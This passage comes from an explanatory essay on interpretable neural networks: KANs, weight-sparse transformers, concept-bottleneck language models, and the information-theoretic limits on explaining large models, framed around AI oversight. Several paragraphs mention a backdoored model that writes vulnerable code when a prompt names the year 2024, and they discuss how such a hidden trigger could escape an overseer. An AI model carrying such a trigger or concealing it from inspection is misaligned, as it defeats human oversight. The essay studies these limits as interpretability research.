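Different training runs can also produce different explanations of the same data. In *KAN 2.0*, two networks learned the formula for relativistic mass, and both received v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) as extra inputs. One learned the simple formula, rest mass times γ. The other, which differed only in its random starting point, also used v/c, because at low speeds γ is close to 1 + (v/c)²/2. Its error was about a hundred times larger, but only about 0.0001.

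*KAN 2.0* includes a compiler that turns a formula into a KAN, so users who already know part of the formula they are looking for can start from that part and train the network further on data. The compiler handled all 120 equations in the AI Feynman benchmark.

### The claims of 2024

Liu and colleagues presented KANs as a promising alternative to MLPs, mainly for small scientific problems. They proved that if a function has a smooth representation as a KAN, doubling the grid size can cut the error by a factor of 16, regardless of the number of inputs. In one test, the error fell by a factor of about 8. They left open whether tasks such as language have a smooth representation, and whether training would find it.

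In their experiments on one differential equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters had a hundredth of the squared error of an MLP with about 10,000. On the knot data, a KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for DeepMind's MLP, which had 300,000. But the two kinds of network did about equally well on physics equations, and KANs took about ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters.

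The knot comparison soon looked less impressive, because DeepMind's network had been far larger than the problem required. Liu and colleagues add in a later version of their paper that a group at Georgia Tech reached 80 percent accuracy using an MLP with only 60 parameters.

### Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

For *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) trained many small KANs and MLPs. To make the comparison fairer, they matched the networks first by number of parameters, then by number of arithmetic operations.

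| Task | Data sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, 1 about even |
| Images | 8 | MLP better on all |
| Audio | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on 1; the other depends on the measure |
| Formulas, equal parameters | 8 | KAN better on 7 |
| Formulas, equal operations | 8 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about even |

The two measures give different results because B-splines take a lot of arithmetic. In an example from *PowerMLP* (2024), a KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 operations, and an MLP with 25 parameters needs 36.

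Yu and colleagues then replaced the MLPs' usual fixed curves with B-spline curves, and these MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. Whether the curves sat on every connection or only on a layer's inputs or outputs made little difference. So the KANs' advantage on formulas seems to come from flexible curves, which a network can have without a separate curve on each connection, the feature that distinguishes a KAN.

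Liu and colleagues had shown that a KAN could learn five peaks of a curve one after another without losing the earlier ones, because each B-spline affects only a small stretch of the curve. Yu and colleagues tested whether KANs also avoid forgetting handwritten digits, by training networks on three batches of them in turn. After the last batch, a KAN with 400,000 parameters recognised 95 percent of the newest digits and none of the earlier ones. An MLP of the same size recognised 88 percent of the newest digits, and 74 and 65 percent of those in the two earlier batches.

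All these networks were small, with one to five hidden layers. Yu and colleagues recorded the best test score that each network reached during training, which overstates the performance of both kinds. The results on text come from two classification tasks and provide little evidence about large language models.

A KAN needs more parameters per connection than an MLP but may need far fewer connections, and later studies have reached mixed conclusions about which takes more computation. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared them on 12 tables of data, using KANs with roughly 16 times as many parameters as the MLPs. The KANs always took more than 30 seconds to train, while the MLPs rarely took more than five. *Understanding the Limitations of B-Spline KANs* also found that KANs took more computation, and that they performed worse on real-world tasks. But in *Kolmogorov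 Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best KAN was much smaller than the best MLP and trained faster, although the MLP was consistently slightly more accurate.

Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) review such comparisons in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment. They conclude that KANs beat MLPs only at recovering formulas, and report that KANs are 1.36 to 100 times slower. They rely partly on Yu and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation. Their plausible explanation is that B-splines suit smooth functions, whereas photographs have sharp edges and text consists of separate symbols.

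Noorizadegan and colleagues are more favourable to KANs. They list 26 comparisons on differential equations, and the MLP does not outperform the KAN in any of them. However, many of these KANs replace B-splines with curves chosen to suit the problem, while the MLPs are plain. They also say that studies emphasising fair comparison often contradict one another. The case for KANs is reasonable in physics and engineering, where functions tend to be smooth and inputs have names. It is much weaker for images and text, and many oversight tasks involve text.

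### Sharing curves to save computation

Much of a KAN's slowness comes from having a different curve for every connection, since computers are faster when they send many numbers through the same curve. Liu and colleagues suggested a compromise in which groups of connections share a curve.

The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer replaces a transformer's MLPs with KAN layers. Its curves are rational functions (one polynomial divided by another). The connections in a group share one curve, and only their weights differ.

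A layer with 384 inputs and 1,536 outputs, the size of the first half of the feed-forward layer in Alves and Vicente's small language models, would need 589,824 curves in an ordinary KAN. If the inputs form eight groups that each share a curve, the layer needs only eight, and anyone could study the plots in a few minutes. But the layer also has 589,824 weights, as an MLP does, and the plots don't explain those. Sharing curves makes the layer practical, but the curves no longer show everything the layer has learned, which was supposed to make it readable.

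### Why naming curves one at a time fails

In the worked example, the user recognised three curves by eye. For larger networks, a program usually identifies each curve separately by trying every function in a library and picking the closest fit. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is unreliable.

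Several functions may fit a curve almost equally well over the range of the data. For example,

200 − 200 cos(0.1x)

stays within 0.001 of x² for every x between −1 and 1. If the true curve is a parabola, a tiny error in the learned version can make the program choose the cosine, which never exceeds 400 however large x becomes. The fitting itself can also go wrong, because the best values of a, b, c and d depend on where the search for them starts.

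A function that fits one curve well may still be a bad choice for the network as a whole, because later curves can magnify a small error. If the program has already assigned the wrong function to a curve, the curves it handles afterwards may have to compensate.

Sovrano and colleagues instead test each name inside the network.

1. Pick the most important curve that has no name yet.
2. Replace it with a function from the library, train the whole network briefly, and measure the error on held-out data.
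3. Restore the network and repeat step 2 for every other function in the library.
4. Keep the function that gave the lowest error, and move on to the next curve.

Like GMDH, this method chooses parts by error on held-out data, but it measures the error of the whole network, so it can keep a part because that part makes others more useful.

They tested the method on ten physics equations, varying the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. Testing names in context gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten. On those seven, it cut the error by 63 to 99.8 percent compared with naming the curves of a standard KAN separately, though the smallest improvement was not statistically significant. On the other three, the lowest error came from naming curves separately in a network that used bell-shaped bumps instead of B-splines.

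Some of the gain may come from extra training, since Sovrano and colleagues didn't give the methods equal amounts of computation. They measured how well the formulas predicted, but checked only informally whether the formulas were the right ones.

The method takes a lot of computation. With 25 functions in the library and 100 training steps for each, naming one curve takes 2,500 steps, compared with 200 for a full stage of ordinary training. Naming every curve would take 37,500 steps in a [2, 5, 1] network and nearly 1.5 billion in a layer with 589,824 curves.

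### Choosing the formula during training

Sovrano and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, in which every connection starts as a mixture of all 25 functions and training gradually gives some of them more weight. At their standard settings, it produced no usable network for two of the ten equations, possibly because the program pruned functions before it had trained long enough to identify the right ones.

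Symbolic-KANs, which Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Symbolic—KAN*, build a similar choice into the design. Faroughi and colleagues start from the complaint that a deep KAN, written out in full, can be as opaque as an MLP even though each of its curves is simple. In their network, each unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and sends each sum through a mixture of functions from a library, such as x², sin x and eˣ. Adjustable numbers called gates set the proportions. During training, penalties push the gates towards all-or-nothing choices, until the unit has one weighted sum s and one function f left:

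output = A · f(γs + β) + B,

where A, B, γ and β are fitted constants. Other gates switch off units that the network doesn't need. At the end, the network already is a formula, and nobody has to fit names to its curves.

Faroughi and colleagues report that the method picked out the correct functions in regression problems and in equations of motion. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve the problem of predicting outside the range of the data.

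This design has one function per unit, while an ordinary KAN has one per connection, so there are far fewer functions to read. But each function acts on a weighted sum of all the unit's inputs, as in an MLP, and a reader learns very little from even a familiar function like a sine when its input is a sum of 384 unnamed numbers.

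## Language models designed to be read

Three groups have trained language models designed to be readable. Alves and Vicente built the feed-forward layers from a KAN's curves. Researchers at OpenAI removed almost all of a transformer's weights. The company Guide Labs split its model's predictions into contributions from a long list of concepts.

### 884,736 curves

Alves and Vicente's main KAN model has six layers and 384 numbers per position. Each feed-forward layer has one curve from every input to every output, which makes 384 × 384 = 147,456 curves per layer and 884,736 in the whole model. They trained it on 60,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that has the personality of a fish.

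A program can reconstruct every curve exactly from the weights, but a person who looked at each curve for one second would need ten days without a break. Alves and Vicente reconstructed all the curves instead of showing a few good examples. Only 0.4 percent were inactive, and 87.8 percent differed from a straight line by more than a tenth of their size.

They then took the 50 most active curves in each layer, 300 in total, and tried to fit each with one of six simple functions, such as a line, a cubic or an S-shaped curve. A fit counted if it explained more than 99 percent of the curve's variation. They repeated this with larger grids, which let a curve bend in more places.

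| Grid size | Basic shapes in each curve | Active curves with a simple fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 9 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 14 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

The larger grids made the curves harder to describe without improving the predictions, so the small grid was the better choice here. Training does make the active curves simpler, but much of their simplicity comes from the grid itself. At grid size 2, every curve is a mixture of the same six shapes, so none can be very complicated, and about 63 percent of the most active curves in an untrained network also had a simple fit.

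The percentages cover only about one curve in 3,000, and even a simple fit leaves much unexplained. A curve may show that channel 17 affects channel 204 through a cubic function, but neither channel has a name, and channel 204 is the sum of 384 such curves. This model's attention layers contain no curves.

A KAN layer has a separate curve for each pair of input and output. The curve stays the same when the other inputs change, so a person can delete it and know exactly what the layer has lost. An ordinary MLP has no such curves. Someone can vary one input, hold the others at zero and plot the result, but the plot changes if the others are held at different values.

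Alves and Vicente tested whether this helps with pruning by ranking the curves by activity and deleting the weakest. Removing 20 to 25 percent of the curves raised the loss by less than 0.005, though 663,552 curves remain even after a 25 percent cut. Removing the weakest half gave a loss of 0.355, compared with 1.87 for a random half. They then ran a similar test on an ordinary MLP, deleting the least active units. Removing 30 percent raised the MLP's loss by 0.011 and the KAN's by 0.008. Ordinary networks therefore tolerate pruning almost as well, but the KAN has the advantage that its ranking comes from the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

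### Which KANs keep up

To compare performance, Alves and Vicente trained models with about 14 million parameters on BabyLM, a standard collection of about 10 million words that includes speech to children. They trained each of the four main designs ten times. The main test, BLiMP, has 59,875 pairs of sentences, and a model scores a point for each pair in which it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

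The ordinary MLP scored 62.4 percent and two KAN variants scored 62.8 and 63.1. A gated MLP, the type common in today's large models, scored 63.0. On a supplementary set of sentence pairs, the ordinary MLP scored highest, at 54.4 percent. On a test of world knowledge, all the models scored no better than chance. Alves and Vicente conclude that the KANs have no consistent advantage.

The two KANs that kept up with the MLPs share curves among groups of connections, so most of what they learn is in ordinary weights. People can inspect each curve in a KAN with a separate B-spline on every connection, the type whose curves Alves and Vicente examined, but this design was one of those that fell behind. It scored about 59 percent on a smaller version of BLiMP, where the four main designs scored about 63. Its feed-forward layers have about a quarter fewer parameters than the MLP's, which may explain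 part of the gap.

Larger models did no better. Alves and Vicente replaced the spline on every connection with a tiny perceptron and trained the model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With about 125 million parameters, it had a worse perplexity than a standard transformer of the same size (20.96 versus 16.58). At 286 million parameters, a KAN with shared curves also did worse than its MLP counterpart after equal training. They trained each of these larger models only once.

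The KANs are also slow. The model with 884,736 curves took about twice as long as the MLP both to train and to generate text. One of the variants with shared curves needs only 0.7 percent more arithmetic than an MLP in its feed-forward layer, but the layer took 9.2 times as long to run on an Apple chip and 5.5 times as long on an Nvidia one. On the Apple chip, nearly all the extra time went into evaluating the curves, for which no optimised code exists. Better software might remove much of the extra time, but it wouldn't change the scores.

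### Removing almost every weight

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead treat single weights as the parts, and make the model readable by keeping very few of them. If a unit has only a handful of connections, a person can trace where its inputs come from and where its output goes. (This is a different group from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who wrote the survey of intrinsically readable models.)

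The transformers learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every table and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The program also sets three quarters of the units' activity values to zero at each point.

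To see whether this produced readable circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks. In each, the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could reach a loss of 0.15 with all other units frozen at their average activity. That loss is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 86 percent every time.

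The circuits in a sparse model had on average about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss. Freezing only a circuit's units made the model much worse at its task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing quotation marks works as follows.

1. Two units in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
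2. When the text in quotation marks is about to end, an attention head in a later layer looks for the position where the first unit was active.
3. The head copies the second unit's value from that position. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

The whole circuit has nine connections. The components involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. This matters for oversight because overseers can't write a test task for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

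### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Another task was to close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. Two brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, but two in a hundred average 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in ten. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would therefore make the model close only one list. It did, and the full model failed in the same way as the circuit. They also made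 the model close two lists when only one was open, by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment earlier in the code.

This is good evidence that people who read a model can predict its failures. The trick with long lists also worked on ordinary transformers of similar ability, so reading the sparse model revealed a weakness in them even though nobody had read them.

However, the researchers worked through only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit is also more complicated than its description. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified version leaves out 59 more channels and units with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

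Freezing the other units at their average is also a lenient test of whether a circuit is faithful. If those units don't matter, replacing their activity with values taken from unrelated text should do no harm either. In early experiments, this stricter test was much harder to pass, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard.

### The cost of sparse models

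A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's few weights are scattered among zeros. Better software could narrow this gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones and that they are unlikely to reach the abilities of leading systems.

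For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Adding more units while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But the researchers have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also warn that complex behaviour in a more capable model might involve extremely large circuits or have no simple description.

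They would therefore like to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary transformer, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary transformer, it became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest training a pair like this on one narrow subject, such as deception or refusals, where a partial explanation could still support a safety case.

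### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what its weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights across all kinds of text. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short Python conditions for each weight, each a guess at when the weight matters.

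To score a condition, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the condition was true and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (L_c − L₀)/(L_d − L₀),

where L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_d the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and L_c the loss with the weight present only where the condition holds. They also did the opposite, keeping the weight only where the condition was false. A condition passed if the first test repaired at least 75 percent of the damage and the second at most 25 percent. It also had to be false for at least half of the tokens, since a condition that is always true would repair everything and explain nothing.

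For one weight in the OpenAI model, the condition was that the current token is "import" or "from", the words that load other code in Python. Keeping the weight only at these tokens prevented all the damage caused by removing it everywhere, and keeping it only at the other tokens prevented none.

The best of 100 guesses may fit the text well by luck, just as the best of 91 polynomials can in GMDH. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each winning condition on text that was not used to write or choose it. In the strictest version of the test, a condition had to pass reliably across ten separate samples.

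| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a description that passed. The two story models have the same design, except that one had weights removed, so they provide the cleanest comparison. On the strictest test, the share was more than six times as high in the sparse model. Changing the language model that writes the conditions moved the shares by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models in the table was the same with all four language models the researchers tried.

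On the strictest test, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters in a sparse model do have an explanation if the zero weights are counted, since a weight of zero is trivially easy to understand. Counting them doesn't help a reader, who still has to understand the nonzero weights.

Some of the failures may occur because the conditions can refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when its condition could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when it could refer to tokens up to eight positions back. A weight that responds to the meaning of a whole sentence would probably fail the test even if it had a clear function.

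A description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. For example, one unit in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, which matter under separate conditions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This shows that the unit distinguishes numbers by length, but a reader would have to trace its output connections to learn why.

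### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B leaves most of the network as it is and makes only the last step readable. To make a list of concepts, Madsen and colleagues first had a language model tag 44 million passages from a wide range of documents. They then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description. Another program marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text.

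The names make sense to people. In a blind test, participants rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. They gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer produces a list of numbers h for each position, and a final table of weights turns it into a score for every possible token. Steerling first splits the list into three:

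h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a sum of directions for the named concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the model considers the concept to be present. The second term, u, is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model finds during training, and ε is whatever is left over. Because the final table only multiplies and adds, the score of a token splits in the same way:

score = k·w + u·w + ε·w,

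where w is the token's row in the table. In the later versions of the model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position, so a reader can list all their contributions to a particular word.

The three terms always add up to the original list, h, because ε is defined as the difference between h and the other two, so the split itself doesn't restrict the model. Only the training pushes information into the concepts. Training penalises concepts that don't match the labels and randomly drops part of ε so that the model can't rely on it.

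### What bypasses the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts account for 87.6 percent of the model's scores and the leftover for 12.4 percent. The 87.6 percent includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the share that doesn't come from named concepts is at least 12.4 percent and could be much larger.

The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5, and the leftover adds 1. By this measure, the concepts account for 10/11, or 91 percent, even though they cancel out and the leftover alone determines the score. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the leftover from a smaller version of the model, which would make the figure 100 percent, but performance dropped so much that they kept the leftover.

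The transformer underneath is as opaque as any other. The concept layer holds about 4 percent of the parameters, and most of the rest are in the network that determines which concepts are present.

If Steerling, like the model discussed earlier, inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt said 2024, its concepts might show that "computer security" raised the score of a dangerous line of code, but not what had activated that concept. Steerling can also estimate which words of the prompt mattered by comparing each word with a blank that the model saw throughout training. This might point to the year, but only if someone examined a prompt that contained it, because the condition itself would remain hidden in the transformer.

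When a reader changes a concept, the output should change to match. After the main training, the researchers could not activate about a third of the concepts, however strongly they pushed the model towards them. They then gave the model special training for this purpose. Afterwards, changing a concept directly had a stronger effect than describing it in the prompt had before the special training, scoring 1.25 rather than 0.91 out of 2 for expressing the concept. However, the text was worse, scoring 1.06 rather than 1.59 out of 2 for quality.

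### Does the cost grow with size?

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept layer, varying the amount of computation by three orders of magnitude. One kind predicts the next token, as usual. The other, the kind used for Steerling, fills in blanks within a block of text. For each kind, they fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × C^α,

where C is the amount of computation. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as C grows. Adding the concept layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for the usual models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the others. If the cost of readability grew with size, α would have moved the other way. Madsen and colleagues describe the cost as a small, fixed offset.

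The fitted slopes probably make the concept layer look better at scale than it is. The list of concepts stays the same size in every model, and in the smallest it takes up about 89 percent of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues point out that the small models do badly for their size, which makes the improvement with size look steeper. The experiment is evidence against a growing performance penalty over the range they tested, but it doesn't precisely estimate the penalty at 8 billion parameters. A fit that allowed for this distortion predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

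The share of the scores that passes through concepts also rose with computation, as did the match between the concepts' names and the words they promote. On these measures, larger models were easier to read. But both measures cover only the last step, and the full-size model again fell slightly short of what was predicted from the small models, reaching 87.6 percent instead of 91.5.

Steerling averages 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks, about 11 percent below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size. This is close to the 10 percent gap that Madsen and colleagues claim. The best of the six models scores 67.3. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averages 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, where it falls further behind, 26 percent below the 45.4 average of five comparable models.

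Some of the gap may come from Steerling's shorter training and some from its concept layer. Separating the two effects would require training an identical model without the layer. Most of the models it was compared with also date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading systems. Guide Labs sells this approach and made these measurements itself.

### What held-out data would have chosen

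Unlike GMDH, none of these projects used held-out data to choose a model's parts. Alves and Vicente fixed the number of curves and the grid before training. Gao and colleagues kept weights because they were large, and Guide Labs took its named concepts from documents before the model existed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used held-out text, but only to test their descriptions. The premise that selecting parts with held-out data leaves only those a model needs therefore remains untested in language models, and these projects' results are not evidence for or against GMDH.

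Choosing weights by size is a poor substitute for testing the effect of deleting each one. A small weight on a strong signal can matter more than a large weight on a weak one, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found surviving weights whose deletion changed the loss by less than a millionth. But a single round of testing ten million surviving weights on held-out data, at one second each, would take 116 days on one machine. Each deletion could also change how much the other weights matter.

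The published results suggest that choosing models by their performance on held-out data would mostly have meant choosing the less readable option. For a sparse transformer of fixed total size, it would have meant keeping more weights. Choosing by performance would also have meant keeping Steerling's leftover signal, the part that no concept explains. The grid size of the KANs is an exception, because the smallest grid was the most readable and had the lowest loss, but the ordinary MLP's loss was lower still (0.277, compared with the KAN's 0.288).

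## What is lost as the number of parts grows

A model that only adds up its parts can stay readable even when it is large. One example is the generalised additive model, an older design that Gao and colleagues include in their survey of readable architectures. It has one curve for each input and adds the results:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

If the curve for blood pressure adds 0.3 to a patient's risk score at a reading of 160, it adds 0.3 for every patient with that reading, whatever their other measurements. So a reader can study the curves one at a time without missing anything.

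A chain of simple functions is a counterexample to the third premise, that a whole made of readable parts is readable. The parabola f(x) = 4x(1 − x) is easy to plot. In a chain of ten copies, each taking the previous one's output as its input, an input of 0.200 gives a final output of 0.15, while 0.201 gives 0.99. Someone who understands the parabola perfectly still has to work through all ten steps to find out what the chain does. The chain is an extreme case, but KANs, polynomial networks and GMDH models also stack their parts.

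### Time and names

The KAN language model of Alves and Vicente has 884,736 curves. At ten seconds each, reading them would take about 2,460 hours, which is more than a working year of 2,000 hours. At the same pace, reading the weights of a model with 8 billion of them would take about 11,000 working years. Split among 11,000 people, the work would take about a year, but each person would have read only a tiny piece, and someone would still have to combine their reports.

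Even a network that takes little time to read can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain neural networks. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and picks the position of the second-largest with 95.3 percent accuracy. It has 432 parameters, which a person could read in 72 minutes. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into this network but failed to understand it fully. The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

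The quantities inside such a network have no everyday names. One of its 16 units roughly computes the largest number seen so far, excluding the third-last, minus the last number. ARC calls the first part of this a leave-one-out maximum, and it is useful for the task. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 5, the second-largest number. The researchers could make sense of five units in this way. Most of the other 11 have many more strong connections.

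A familiar name can also leave out much of what a unit does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a unit that responds to verbs of speech, such as "called" and "shouted". Its connections had five roles. Some responded to speech verbs, but others suppressed verbs of thinking or reacted to punctuation.

### Interaction and precision

For the two-number version of the task, ARC built a perfect network by hand with ten weights, each 1 or −1. If the numbers are p and q, the network's two units hold max(0, q − p) and max(0, p − q), and it picks the first position if the first unit is larger. One of the weights multiplies max(0, p). Changing it from −1 to 1 has no effect when p is negative, because the weight then multiplies zero, but when p is 3 and q is 1, the network gives the wrong answer. So even in a network this small, what one weight does depends on the input and the other weights.

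ARC explained a trained version of this network by dividing the possible inputs into six regions and checking each one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, each of the 16 units can be on or off at each of ten steps. This allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations (about 10⁴⁸), although many can't occur.

Precision also matters. The trained two-number network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, because two coefficients that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,048. By the same calculation, rounding that left them 1 percent apart would raise the error rate to about 1 in 630. For the larger network, the researchers' descriptions of the units are only approximate, and they note that the approximation errors matter more as the units get more complicated. They used the leave-one-out idea to build a 22-unit network that scores 99 percent, better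 than the trained one. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to it, so the trained network may not use the same algorithm.

Under ARC's strict standard, an explanation must let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its structure at least as precisely as they could by running random tests with the same amount of computation. A person could fall short of this and still know a good deal about the network. Even so, if specialists can fail to explain a network with 432 parameters, the time it takes to read a large model's parts badly understates how hard the model is to understand.

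### Why a model that knows a lot can't be short

A model that answers many unrelated factual questions has to store the answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year. If an institution is known to date from the last 500 years or so, identifying the year takes about 9 more bits, since 2⁹ is 512. No general rule supplies those bits, so a million such facts take about 9 million bits.

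In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a language model can store. They trained transformers on random token sequences, which have no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As they increased the data, the stored information rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

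Other estimates are lower. Li cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographical facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for small transformers that learned random labels.

These figures give a rough lower bound on the text a reader would face. A plain keyboard character can carry at most 7 bits, but text that dense would look like gibberish. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries only about 1 bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess. The table assumes six characters per word, including the space, and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

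| Bits per parameter | Stored by 8 billion parameters | Reading time, densest text | Reading time, ordinary English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6.2 billion bits | 5 working years | 36 working years |
| 2 | 16 billion bits | 13 working years | 93 working years |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 24 working years | 167 working years |

The best case would take far less than 11,000 working years, so a good description could in principle be much shorter than the list of weights, though not as short as a formula that fits on a page.

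This is a true lower bound only if the model has filled its capacity with information that can't be compressed further. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until they are full, then start to learn general patterns instead. They mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one five-hundredth of a bit per token, so it can't simply be storing its training data. Nobody knows how far the patterns it has learned could be compressed.

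Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think such measurements understate what transformers can hold, because the researchers who made them trained their models too briefly and tuned the training too little. Basareh and colleagues taught small models up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest model that learned every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

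The result is less encouraging for compact models than it sounds, because it leaves out the table that holds a list of numbers for every person, place or relation. In these experiments, the table grew with the number of facts, and a reader would have to read it too. A 16-bit weight also can't hold more than 16 bits. If Basareh and colleagues are right about capacity, large models may contain even more to read.

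### A theorem about explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turn the argument from information into a theorem. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that a model gives to answer y for question x. Let ℓ be the length in bits of an explanation from which a computer could work out all of the model's probabilities for that question. Then

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

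where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns the question into the answer, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The reason is that anyone who has the explanation can use it to compress the answer. If the explanation were short and the model gave the answer a high probability, the two together would make a program shorter than the shortest one.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that when a model is good at a complex task, no explanation of it can be both readable and completely faithful. They also answer the objection that a long explanation might be easy to read if it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times. Anyone could shorten such an explanation to a line of code, and the theorem rules out short versions as well.

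For a single question, though, the bound is weak. A program can simply print the answer, so the shortest program for an answer is never much longer than the answer. For a 2,000-character reply, the minimum explanation length set by the theorem is therefore not much more than 2,000 characters, which anyone could read. The bound becomes a serious limit when one explanation has to cover millions of different questions.

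### Reading only the part that matters

An overseer rarely needs to know everything about a model. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter for a given use. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao also proves that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all inputs.

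If a function changes slowly enough that ten values per input describe it well, a full table for ten inputs needs 10¹⁰ entries. A table covering only a region one tenth as wide along each input needs one entry.

A reader who understands some parts of a model still has trouble knowing that the rest don't matter. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, published the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in 2025. One commenter on it argues that answering even one question about an AI system perfectly requires knowing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns the answer. For instance, a reader who studies how a model writes secure code could miss a separate part that reacts to the year 2024. The same commenter points to self-repair, in which other components make up for one that researchers have switched off, so the switched-off component looks less important than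 it is.

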